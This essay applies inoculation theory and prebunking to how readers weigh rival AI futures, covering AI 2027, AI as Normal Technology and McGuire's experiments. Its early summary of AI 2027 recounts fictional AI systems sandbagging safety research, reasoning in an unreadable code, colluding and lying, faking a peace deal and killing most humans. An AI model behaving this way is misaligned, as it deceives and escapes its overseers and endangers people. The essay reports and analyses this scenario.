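# Inoculation and Prebunking Applied to Rival AI Futures

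## Rival accounts of the AI future and the question of reading order

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, holds that people who first see a weakened version of an argument, along with its refutation, are better at resisting the full argument later. Prebunking, the modern application of the theory, warns people about misleading claims or techniques before they encounter them.

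Both ideas bear on a fairly new situation. Since 2025, several groups have published long, incompatible accounts of what AI will do to the world in the next few years, and a reader may well come across more than one. Some are takeover narratives, which describe in detail how AI systems escape human control in the coming years. A counter-scenario is a reply that covers the same years without a takeover. If someone reads a takeover narrative and a week later a counter-scenario, does the first make the second less persuasive? Does the same happen in the reverse order? If so, has the reader become a better judge of the matter or only more stubborn?

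("Inoculation prompting", a way of training AI models in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards, is a different thing with a similar name.)

### A takeover narrative: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years month by month, as the history of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The group drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it readable.

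In the story, OpenBrain creates a feedback loop by training its AI systems to be good at AI research above all, so that each system helps build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 helps the company find better training methods 50% faster than it would without AI help. By March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the rate of progress, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns to coding. By September, with Agent-4, the company makes a year's worth of such progress every week.

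Meanwhile, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OpenBrain's lead shrinks to a few months, and any proposal to slow down starts to look as if it would help China. The training has also gone wrong in a way that is hard to detect. It rewards success at tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. Agent-4 emerges with a drive to succeed and to advance AI research, and treats the rest of its instructions as an annoying constraint. It reasons in an internal code that people cannot read. Its job is to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

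OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence of this, but not proof. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, which suggests it had been holding back, and probes of its internal states raise alarms. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company, and in October 2027 the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

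*AI 2027* splits into different endings at a committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to officials and generals. The United States and China enter an arms race, then sign a peace deal under which both replace their AIs with one shared successor. The deal is a sham that the two sets of AIs arrange at the expense of both countries. In mid-2030 the successor finds that people are getting in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

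In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the channel that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then builds a less capable model that reasons in readable English, and progresses from there to superintelligence by April 2028. Humans keep control, though in practice that means a committee of about ten to twenty executives and officials. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they recommend neither ending.

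### How the dates have moved

In a note added in November 2025, the scenario's authors explain that 2027, the year in its title, was their modal year (the single most likely one) when it came out, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later. In a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo recalled his own median as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

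The estimates then moved later, before moving earlier again. In July 2025 the authors reported changes to their model that made its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Around the turn of the year the press picked up the delay, including in a Guardian headline about a leading expert delaying the possible destruction of humanity. The authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. By April, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the real world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

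The largest jump came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. The forecasters estimate that this puts AI's own contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an effect that large by November below 4%.

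A superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher are different milestones, so these figures don't form a single series. Still, the forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

### The opposing argument

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as the scenario. Their sense of "normal" includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, as they say both utopian and dystopian writing does.

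Much of their case concerns the stages between an invention and its effects. Narayanan lays these out in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The first stage is a method, such as large language models, and the second is a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start making simple apps with the product, and eventually people adapt what they do to it. Narayanan points out that no one can tell from a model's good scores whether the products will be useful. If each stage has its own speed, a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

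In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a faster-moving field. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They see alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, as one defence among many, and the general resilience of society as the most neglected.

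They also draw a chart that places people by how seriously they take AI's potential on one axis and the bottlenecks between capability and effect on the other. They call people who score high on potential and low on bottlenecks technological determinists. They put many heads of AI companies in that corner, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities down. *AI 2027* would fit the description fairly well.

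This statement and the AI Futures Project's latest revision both appeared on 10 November 2026. From METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues report that they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research and that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both findings could easily be true, because a laboratory can gain a lot of speed from systems that could not run the research alone. The two camps disagree about how long that in-between state will last and what happens outside the laboratory when it ends.

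### Rival stories and rival arguments

*AI as Normal Technology* is a rival argument rather than a rival story. It has no fictional company like OpenBrain or plot event like the October vote, and its reasons apply to many possible futures, whereas a story has to commit to one.

Lifland describes a drawback of that commitment in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. A story of ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told. The same calculation applies to a counter-scenario of the same length, so a reader who drops one story because the other feels more vivid has made a mistake. Comparing the stories is still useful because it shows the exact step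 at which they diverge, and the reader can then ask which version of that step is more likely. *AI 2027* defends its own method on similar grounds, saying that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had simply claimed that a cleverer system would find some way to win.

They also planned to award thousands in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and invited readers to branch off wherever the story first goes wrong. They have written two full stories without an AI takeover themselves, the slowdown ending and *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). In the second, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing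 race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen on the alternative: "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo".

These two scenarios fit the definition of a counter-scenario only loosely, because neither comes from an opponent. *Plan A* is a recommendation, and in both scenarios people prevent a takeover because they see it coming and act. A reader could fully believe either one and still accept every premise of the race ending.

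A sceptic's counter-scenario would need the chain of events to break without anyone intervening. It might cover the same months, with Agent-3 writing all of OpenBrain's code while ministries and car plants change at about their usual speed. It could naturally branch off at the point in the slowdown ending where OpenBrain starts converting car factories in early 2028, expecting to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year. AI 2027 admits that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines, but defends the pace by arguing that superintelligent systems would be directing the work.

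### One reader, two orders

Nora, a hypothetical reader, teaches history and has no settled opinion about AI. She could read *AI 2027* first and the sceptic's counter-scenario a week later, or read them in the opposite order.

If a reader starts with *AI 2027*, she reaches the counter-scenario's passage about slow factories already knowing the reply that superintelligent managers would speed them up, and she may find the objection weaker. If she starts with the counter-scenario, she reaches *AI 2027*'s million robots a month prepared to doubt them, and she may find the rest of the race ending less convincing. No experiment has yet compared the two orders directly, so these reactions are guesses.

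Outside the thought experiment, more people probably read the takeover story first. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. An article in Prospect covers Kokotajlo's warnings before *AI as Normal Technology*, which it describes as important but much less hyped. Some people may only read one side, because Kapoor and colleagues see polarization between those who take the technology seriously and those who take the bottlenecks seriously.

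### Resistance, entrenchment and better judgement

Resistance is how much less an opposing message moves a prepared person than an unprepared one. Suppose Nora puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 30% after reading *AI 2027*, then lowers it to 25% after reading the counter-scenario. Suppose also that a similar person who started at 30% without having read *AI 2027* would have dropped to 15%. The counter-scenario moved Nora five points instead of fifteen, so her resistance is ten points.

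The number leaves open whether she was right to stay where she was. To find that out, give her two different counter-scenarios. One turns on a reasonable point, that nobody has ever converted factories at anything like the speed the story needs. The other turns on a bad one: the authors were certain of 2027, then gave the date up, so nothing else they wrote deserves attention. (They were not certain of it, and their latest forecast is back in 2027.)

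If Nora's judgement has improved, the good argument, the factory point, moves her by perhaps ten points, and the bad one, the point about dates, hardly moves her at all. If she has become entrenched, she holds her view more firmly and responds less to good arguments against it, so neither text shifts her by more than a point or two. An experimenter who tested only the bad argument would record strong resistance in both cases and could not tell whether her judgement had improved.

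*AI 2027* could plausibly produce the entrenched version. In its race ending, the months before the catastrophe are calm and prosperous, people mock safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened, and each quiet week increases trust in an AI that is waiting to act. Deceptive systems would indeed look harmless for as long as that suited them, but a reader who takes this point too far can treat every piece of good news as a sign of hidden danger, and then nothing could count against the story. A reader who began with *AI as Normal Technology* can similarly dismiss any new capability by saying that bottlenecks will limit its effects.

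The forecasts of the past two years offer a rough test of this. Whichever account they had read first, readers who followed the evidence had some reason to worry less in the winter of 2025–26 and a stronger reason to worry more in November 2026. Someone whose views shifted on neither occasion may have been very resistant to persuasion but unresponsive to the evidence. And if a counter-scenario correctly identifies a weak step in *AI 2027*, someone with good judgment who has already read it should change their mind about as much as anyone else, which an experimenter would record as no resistance.

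## Inoculation theory: how refuting a weakened argument builds resistance

McGuire began with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, which he called cultural truisms. For example, American students around 1960 agreed that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if at all possible, and few had ever heard anyone argue the opposite. He expected counterarguments to weaken such beliefs easily.

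McGuire expected this because of what he called selective exposure: people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding opposing arguments, and much less by building up reasons in favour. Avoidance is almost completely successful with a truism, since hardly anyone argues against it. The believer becomes very confident but gets no practice at defending the belief. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no immunity to the first germ that gets in.

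One way to strengthen a belief like this is a supportive defence, a message that gives only reasons for the belief. McGuire thought most of it would be wasted, because a student who finds toothbrushing obviously right has no motive to study more reasons for it. A refutational defence presents arguments against the belief along with answers to them, so the student already has a reply when an opponent makes the same arguments at full strength. It also gives the student a small shock by showing that there is a case against toothbrushing. Inoculation researchers call this recognition that a belief may come under attack "threat". A student who feels it should start looking for further reasons to hold the belief, and those might help even against arguments that were not in the defence.

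An inoculation message weakens the opposing argument by refuting it. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) explains that the argument must be strong enough to set off resistance but not so strong that it wins the person over.

McGuire further predicted that if supportive messages fail because people are too complacent to use them, they should start to work once a refutational message has disturbed that complacency. They should help most against new arguments, for which people have no ready-made answers.

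### The 1961 experiment

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire tested these ideas on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. He used four health truisms: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, penicillin had almost always been a great benefit, everyone should brush after every meal, and everyone should see a doctor at least once a year.

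The students did not know that the study was about persuasion. McGuire told them he was developing a test of analytic ability for choosing senior government staff, and asked them to underline the crucial clause in each paragraph of some passages on health. They had five minutes for each passage of about 600 words. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements about the four beliefs on a 15-point scale, supposedly so that McGuire could check whether their own opinions had affected their analysis.

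One supportive defence of yearly check-ups was that they reduce epidemics and catch illness while it is easier to cure. One refutational defence rebutted the objections that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack message opened with the claim that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on the value of yearly check-ups, then developed two objections in detail with what looked like facts. Some students read the objections that their defence had already rebutted, while others read new ones, such as that yearly check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

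Each student received a different combination of messages on each of the four topics, which let McGuire compare many arrangements at once. These are the mean beliefs for the conditions in which any defence came before the attack:

| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
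| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive and refutational | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered belief from 12.44 to 9.94. After a refutational defence, an attack using the refuted arguments left belief at 12.16, so the defence prevented about 89% of the loss. The same kind of defence prevented about 1% of the loss when the attack used new arguments, which left belief at 9.96.

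The second figure was a problem for McGuire's theory. A refutational defence was supposed to prompt students to find reasons of their own, as well as giving them answers. There was no sign that they had found any, and the defence failed against arguments it had not answered, as would be expected if it only gave them answers.

The students who read both kinds of defence did much better against new arguments. They ended at 11.25, so the combination prevented about 52% of the damage, although a supportive defence alone had given no reliable protection. This fits McGuire's prediction that people use supportive reasons once they have learned that their belief is open to attack. Oddly, the combination prevented only about 63% of the damage from the refuted arguments, less than the refutational defence alone. McGuire concluded that the supportive part added nothing there. Some of his conditions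 had as few as 24 responses, so individual means in the table could easily be off by a few tenths of a point.

McGuire thought the refutational defence had done so badly against new arguments because students read the defence and the attack in a single sitting. In two earlier studies, which left two days and a week between defence and attack, refutational defences had protected well against new arguments. Someone who has never had to defend toothbrushing may need a few days to think of reasons for it, whereas a supportive message supplies those reasons immediately. McGuire therefore predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a while after a refutational defence, then fade as the motivation to think of reasons wore off.

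McGuire had also expected a defence to work better after an attack than before it, because a strong attack should shake people out of their complacency more thoroughly than a refutational message can. Half of the conditions that combined a defence with an attack used this later defence, which he called restoration. The results showed no appreciable difference. With both kinds of defence combined, belief averaged 11.93 when the defence came after the attack and 11.40 when it came before it, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. It also didn't matter whether the supportive or the refutational message came first.

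McGuire suspected that order might matter more if the messages were further apart. He also saw that this would be hard to test, because a longer gap gives the last message an advantage for being more recent, which would make a defence that comes last look more effective than it is.

### Persuasion and resistance in the same results

Among students who faced no attack (the first column of the table), those who read the supportive defence had the highest mean belief, 13.48, about a point above those who read nothing. Among students who read the same defence and then faced an attack, the mean was 10.54, which is 2.94 points lower. The attack lowered the mean for students with no preparation by slightly less, 2.50 points. A researcher who had stopped before the attack would have recommended the supportive defence over the other three, even though it gave the least protection.

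A message can therefore strengthen a belief without making it resistant to later attack. McGuire noted that the immediate effect of a defence was a poor guide to the protection it gave.

The refutational defence may itself have weakened belief. Students who read it and faced no attack averaged 11.30, below those who had read nothing. This low average may be due to chance, since only the supportive defence had changed belief by a statistically reliable amount. Students who went on to face the refuted arguments also averaged higher, at 12.16, and a hostile essay is unlikely to have strengthened anyone's belief. But the drop might be partly real, because a refutational message tells people about objections they had never heard.

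This affects how to interpret the 1% figure, which compares the two groups' beliefs after they read new arguments. Both groups ended at the same level. If the refutational defence really had lowered belief to 11.30 beforehand, the new arguments lowered it by only another 1.34 points, compared with 2.50 for the unprepared students. The defence would then have created resistance, but its initial reduction in belief would have cancelled the benefit. McGuire's data can't be used to tell which interpretation is right, because he measured each student's belief on each topic only once.

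*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) replicated a companion experiment that McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961. The replication involved 679 students at Dutch universities and two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Students first read a refutational defence, a supportive defence or nothing, and recorded their beliefs. Two to seven days later, they read an attack and recorded their beliefs again.

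Belief fell by 2.22 points on McGuire's scale among students who had read nothing, by 2.40 among those with a supportive defence, and by only 1.40 among those with a refutational defence. The refutational defence therefore prevented a little over a third of the loss. As in 1961, the supportive group began highest, at 13.38 against 12.91 for the refutational group, but then lost its lead. It ended at 10.97, almost the same as the 10.91 of the students who had read nothing.

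This is good evidence that inoculation does something beyond ordinary persuasion, since the refutational group finished higher despite starting lower. The effect was uneven across the two topics. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points with a refutational defence and 3.04 without one. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that their antibiotics texts, which were McGuire's originals, may have lost credibility with age.

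They also had trouble finding truisms. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached the average score of 13 that they required of a truism. In the main experiment, they excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on at least one belief. The successful replication therefore applies to people who already agreed with the position being defended.

Some of the old truisms have also held up poorly as advice. Few doctors would now tell every healthy adult to have a chest X-ray each year. A student in 1961 who read the refutational defence would have counted as a success for still believing in yearly X-rays after the attack, and as a failure for changing their mind. McGuire's procedure did not depend on whether the belief was correct. He told the students at the end that he had prepared all the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence.

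### Contested beliefs

McGuire warned that his results might not carry over to beliefs people already know are controversial. People who expect opposition to their beliefs have less need to be shocked into defending them, so a supportive message should help them more than it helped his students, and a refutational message should add less. They might even avoid refutational messages, which would remind them how strong the other side's arguments are. He also noted that his students had no choice about reading the attack, and that an argument from a friend, or one a person had chosen to read, might work differently.

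Most later inoculation research has covered more contested subjects, such as politics and vaccination. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined the results of many such experiments. It included none of McGuire's own because, as Fransen and colleagues explain, his reports gave too few statistics. Its evidence is therefore largely separate from that in the table above.

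Banas and Rains reported their results as d, a measure that allows comparison between experiments with different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically fall from their group's average. A d of 0 means the averages are the same, and a d of 1 means they are one standard deviation apart.

Across 41 comparisons with 10,660 participants, people who received an inoculation message were more resistant than people who received no message (d = 0.43). If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person holds on to the belief better than about 67% of people who received no message, where 50% would mean no effect. The advantage over people who received a supportive message was smaller (d = 0.22), which puts the average inoculated person ahead of about 59% of them.

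These effects are real, but the two groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen inoculated person will be more resistant than a randomly chosen person who received no message about 62% of the time. If readers' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a d of 0.43 would correspond to a difference of about nine points, and a d of 0.22 to about four.

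The larger figure may also include some ordinary persuasion. Fransen and colleagues point out that many inoculation experiments measure belief only after the attack, so a message that only raised belief beforehand would appear to have created resistance. This objection applies less to the comparison with supportive messages. In both McGuire's experiment and the replication, supportive messages raised belief before the attack more than refutational ones did, which would have favored the supportive group.

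The difference in effect between refutational and supportive defences also fits McGuire's warning. In the replication, which used beliefs close to truisms, the refutational defence was more effective by a little over half a standard deviation. In the meta-analysis, which covered more contested subjects, the difference was less than half as large. The experiments differ in too many ways for this to be a proper test, but we would expect a smaller difference if people who know that a belief is disputed can make better use of one-sided reasons for it.

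McGuire's refutational defence prevented 89% of the damage from refuted arguments but only 1% of the damage from new ones, whereas Banas and Rains found that people resisted both kinds of attack equally well on average. Their data give little support to McGuire's explanation that people need a few days to find reasons of their own. Resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, without the rise and fall he had predicted, and it declined after two weeks.

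The content of the messages might account for some of the difference. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* (Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used an inoculation message about COVID-19 vaccines that listed and rebutted several conspiracy theories. The message also gave supportive reasons, telling readers that very few people had reported adverse effects among millions of doses and that medical authorities in many places had approved the vaccine. In McGuire's terms, this was a combined defence. McGuire's combined defence protected almost as well against new arguments (52%) as against refuted ones (63%). If many modern inoculation messages also combine rebuttals with supportive reasons, the two sets of results disagree less than they seem to.

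*Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (2025), however, describes the findings on refuted and new arguments as still mixed, with some studies showing stronger resistance when people face the same arguments they saw refuted. Even if the average difference across many experiments is zero, some of them may show a large difference. A reader who has seen one objection answered may therefore not be ready for a different one.

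### How much work threat does

Threat is the least clearly supported part of McGuire's theory. He thought it made people build their own defences, and later researchers tried to increase it by adding an explicit forewarning. Jiang and colleagues, for example, began their message by warning readers that media reports and interest groups were trying to attack their attitude to the vaccine, and that some of the arguments might be persuasive enough to make them doubt it. According to Compton, who studied this with Bobi Ivanov, both the forewarning and the refuted arguments create threat, but the forewarning creates most of it when a message contains both.

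If threat drives resistance, messages that create more threat should protect better, but Banas and Rains found no significant relationship between the two. Compton interprets this as a threshold effect, in which people need enough threat to start defending their belief and any more makes no difference. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) takes the same view. This is plausible, especially since Compton also reports that inoculation messages have never produced more than moderate levels of threat, and a relationship would be difficult to detect with so little variation. But the finding is also consistent with threat having very little effect.

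Individual experiments have since separated the two. In *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), inoculation messages designed to protect people's New Year resolutions raised threat by the usual measure but did not improve their attitudes, confidence or intention to keep going. That result is compatible with a threshold theory, since threat might be necessary but not sufficient. The reverse case is harder for such a theory to explain. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) reports that the game made players better at telling misinformation from sound information, but that perceived threat did not account for the improvement.

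The usual questionnaire may be at fault because its questions, about whether the situation feels scary or harmful, suit a physical danger better than a challenge to an opinion. John Banas and Adam Richards therefore distinguished apprehension from the motivation to defend one's attitude. Compton judges from the research so far that motivation fits the theory better.

A reader of *AI 2027* may find Agent-4 frightening without knowing that anyone disputes the story. That reader fears AI but experiences no threat in McGuire's sense, because nothing has suggested that their belief in the story will come under attack. A dry paragraph that mentions a well-argued objection could create that threat without frightening anyone. There is therefore no reason to expect the most alarming scenario to protect its readers' beliefs best.

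The effect of a warning also depends on how much the reader cares about the subject. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people were warned that someone would try to persuade them. When the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, people reinforced their own views and resisted. On less involving topics, they tended to move towards the expected message before receiving it, then resisted once it arrived. So telling an indifferent reader that sceptics will soon try to talk her out of worrying about AI might at first make her worry less.

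Resistance may also come from routes that McGuire's original account left out. Compton describes evidence that inoculation makes an issue seem more important to people, and that they talk about it more afterwards. He also lists a lower opinion of the opposing source as a side effect. People who think less of a source may well be less persuaded by it, but their lower opinion doesn't give them a better answer to its argument.

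### Readers who are undecided or opposed

In the standard experiment, participants already agree with the belief that the message defends. Researchers call this prophylactic, or preventive, inoculation. Therapeutic inoculation uses the same kind of message on people who are undecided or who hold the opposing view. In *Prophylactic versus therapeutic inoculation treatments for resistance to influence*, Compton (2020) treats whether this counts as inoculation as a question about the foundation of the theory, since the original idea was to protect a belief people already held before it was attacked.

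McGuire's restoration condition differs somewhat from the case of an undecided reader, who has no earlier belief to recover. His students were recovering a belief they had held for years, after reading an attack on it and then a defence a few minutes later.

The closest evidence for such readers comes from a three-stage experiment in *Beyond Simple Inoculation* (Ivanov, Rains and colleagues, 2017), with 282 people who were neutral towards a position or opposed to it. Both inoculation and supportive messages moved them towards the position. After a subsequent attack, people who had received either kind of message kept more of their new attitude than the control groups did, and the inoculation messages did better than the supportive ones. So a two-sided message can apparently create a belief and then help to protect it.

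Inoculation seems to protect neutral and opposed people differently from the way McGuire described. In *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation*, Ivanov, Rains and colleagues (2022) returned to the experiment to check whether the messages had raised threat and whether people had produced more arguments against the attack. Both had increased among people who had agreed with the position from the start. Neutral and opposed people were also protected, but they showed neither of the increases that were supposed to produce that protection.

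Compton's 2021 article offers a reason why threat should work differently for opposed readers. Suppose someone who is sure that factories, regulators and human habits will slow AI down reads *AI 2027*. The admission about the pace of the factory conversions reassures her because it states her own opinion. The defence of that pace, which would protect a believer's view, challenges hers. If she finds the defence weak, she might even end up better prepared to resist the takeover argument, having seen and rejected a version of it. That last step is an inference from the theory, and Ivanov and colleagues' results suggest that opposed people can also change their minds.

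Nora has no settled opinion, which makes her easier to persuade and harder to inoculate. Whichever account she reads first will probably shift her opinion, because she has little to weigh it against. She lacks the overconfidence that McGuire saw in his students. She can't feel that her belief about AI takeover is vulnerable until she has one, and by then she may be halfway through the story.

If threat doesn't protect a reader like this, she may just remember the answers. She would then cope well with the objection about car factories, which *AI 2027* raises and answers, and poorly with an objection it never mentions, much as McGuire's students did after a refutational defence alone. Or she may trust a text more because it admits difficulties, in which case the benefit might extend to new objections. Ivanov and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations. An experiment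 could do so by giving undecided readers an account that answers some objections, then challenging it with those objections for half of the readers and with different ones for the rest.

Readers without a prior opinion also make resistance harder to measure. In the earlier example, Nora and her unprepared counterpart both started at 30%. But Nora reached 30% because she had read *AI 2027*. A similar person who has read nothing might start at 10%, with much less room to fall. If the counter-scenario then left Nora at 25% and the other person at 8%, most of the 17-point difference would come from the persuasive effect of *AI 2027*, and an experimenter who measured only at the end could mistake it for resistance. Fransen and colleagues recommend measuring before the first message, after it, and after the attack, which would at least show how much each message changed the reader's estimate.

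Even then, the two people start the last stage from different places. For undecided readers, a better comparison would be a version of the takeover narrative that makes the same case without the objections and replies. If both versions brought readers to about 30%, and the counter-scenario then moved readers of the two-sided version less, the refutations would explain the difference. Banas and Rains found a d of 0.22 for this kind of comparison, between inoculation and supportive messages, which is probably a better starting guess for someone like Nora than 0.43. Both numbers come mainly from short messages that researchers wrote for the purpose, usually followed by an attack within days, so a long story that a reader finishes in an evening and remembers for months could do considerably better or worse.

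## Prebunking: better judgement or general doubt

McGuire's method worked the same way whether or not the belief it protected was correct. Most researchers who use his theory today start from claims they already know to be misleading and try to keep people from believing them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describes prebunking as doing this in advance, usually through inoculation.

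This aim makes success hard to judge. People who get better at spotting false claims will reject more of them, but so will people who have started to doubt everything they read.

### Refuting a claim or exposing a technique

An issue-based prebunk answers a specific claim, while a technique-based prebunk explains a method of manipulation, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, that can turn up in claims on any subject.

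Suppose Nora is about to read *AI 2027*. Someone writing an issue-based prebunk might pick the story's rapid conversion of car factories and answer its defence of that pace by pointing out that even a superintelligent manager has to wait for machine tools to arrive.

A technique-based prebunk would warn her that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, without discussing the robots. Adding a detail, such as the committee's 6–4 vote, can never make a story more likely to come true as told. But it does make the story easier to picture, which may make a reader find it more believable.

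The reply about factories is little use against a takeover story without factories. The warning about detail applies to any scenario, including a counter-scenario with its own ministries and car plants. Its weakness is that it also applies to true accounts. Nora teaches history, and good history books are full of vivid detail. If she starts to treat vividness as a sign of falsehood, she will misjudge many of them.

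Both kinds of prebunk can be passive, where people read or watch the refutation, or active, where they come up with counterarguments themselves, often in a game or quiz. For example, Nora might have to write down her own objections to the robot factories before seeing anyone else's. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues notes that few studies have compared the two forms directly. It also reports that the effects of prebunking last at least a week, and sometimes three months or more if people get brief reminders.

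### Telling judgement apart from doubt

Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate better judgement from general doubt. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but that doesn't mean he can tell aircraft from other blips.

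For prebunking, count a hit each time a person calls a false claim false, and a false alarm each time they call a true claim false. Discernment is then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less false to a reader, who calls it false once that impression passes a cutoff. False claims tend to seem more false than true ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The distance between their averages is d′. If a reader just lowers the cutoff, hits and false alarms both go up and d′ stays the same.

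Here are three possible results for the same reader, one before a prebunk and two after it:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| After, more doubtful | 80% | 42% | 1.04 |
| After, better judgement | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

An experimenter who tested only false claims would see the same ten-point improvement in the second and third rows. But the reader in the second row also rejects another 12% of the true claims, and is no better at telling true claims from false ones. In the third row, she rejects more false claims without rejecting any more true ones.

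Response bias is measured separately, as minus half the sum of the two z values. It is 0 in the first row, where the reader says "false" to half of an even mix. It is −0.32 in the second, and the negative sign means she leans towards "false". In the third row it is −0.16, because she again says "false" more often than in the first, though every additional "false" is correct.

Many studies use a simpler measure that can mislead, the gap between how people treat true claims and false ones. Suppose a credulous reader flags 30% of false claims and 6% of true ones as false, a gap of 24 points. If he becomes more suspicious of everything, he might flag 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. He looks much more discerning by this measure, but his d′ has barely changed, from 1.03 to 1.05.

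When people rate claims on a scale, researchers can avoid this by treating each point of the scale as a possible cutoff and plotting hits against false alarms at each one. The area under the curve is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim as more believable than a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% if the person is guessing.

### Videos that teach techniques

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five short videos they had made about manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers got better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. The team also ran a field study on YouTube with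 22,632 people, in which they showed the videos as ads and quizzed viewers within a day. Correct recognition of the technique rose by about 5% to 10%.

Recognising a technique is a different skill from judging whether to trust something, and the videos in the laboratory experiments improved recognition more than judgements of trustworthiness. The average effect on recognition was d = 0.50, which is large for a video of a minute or two.

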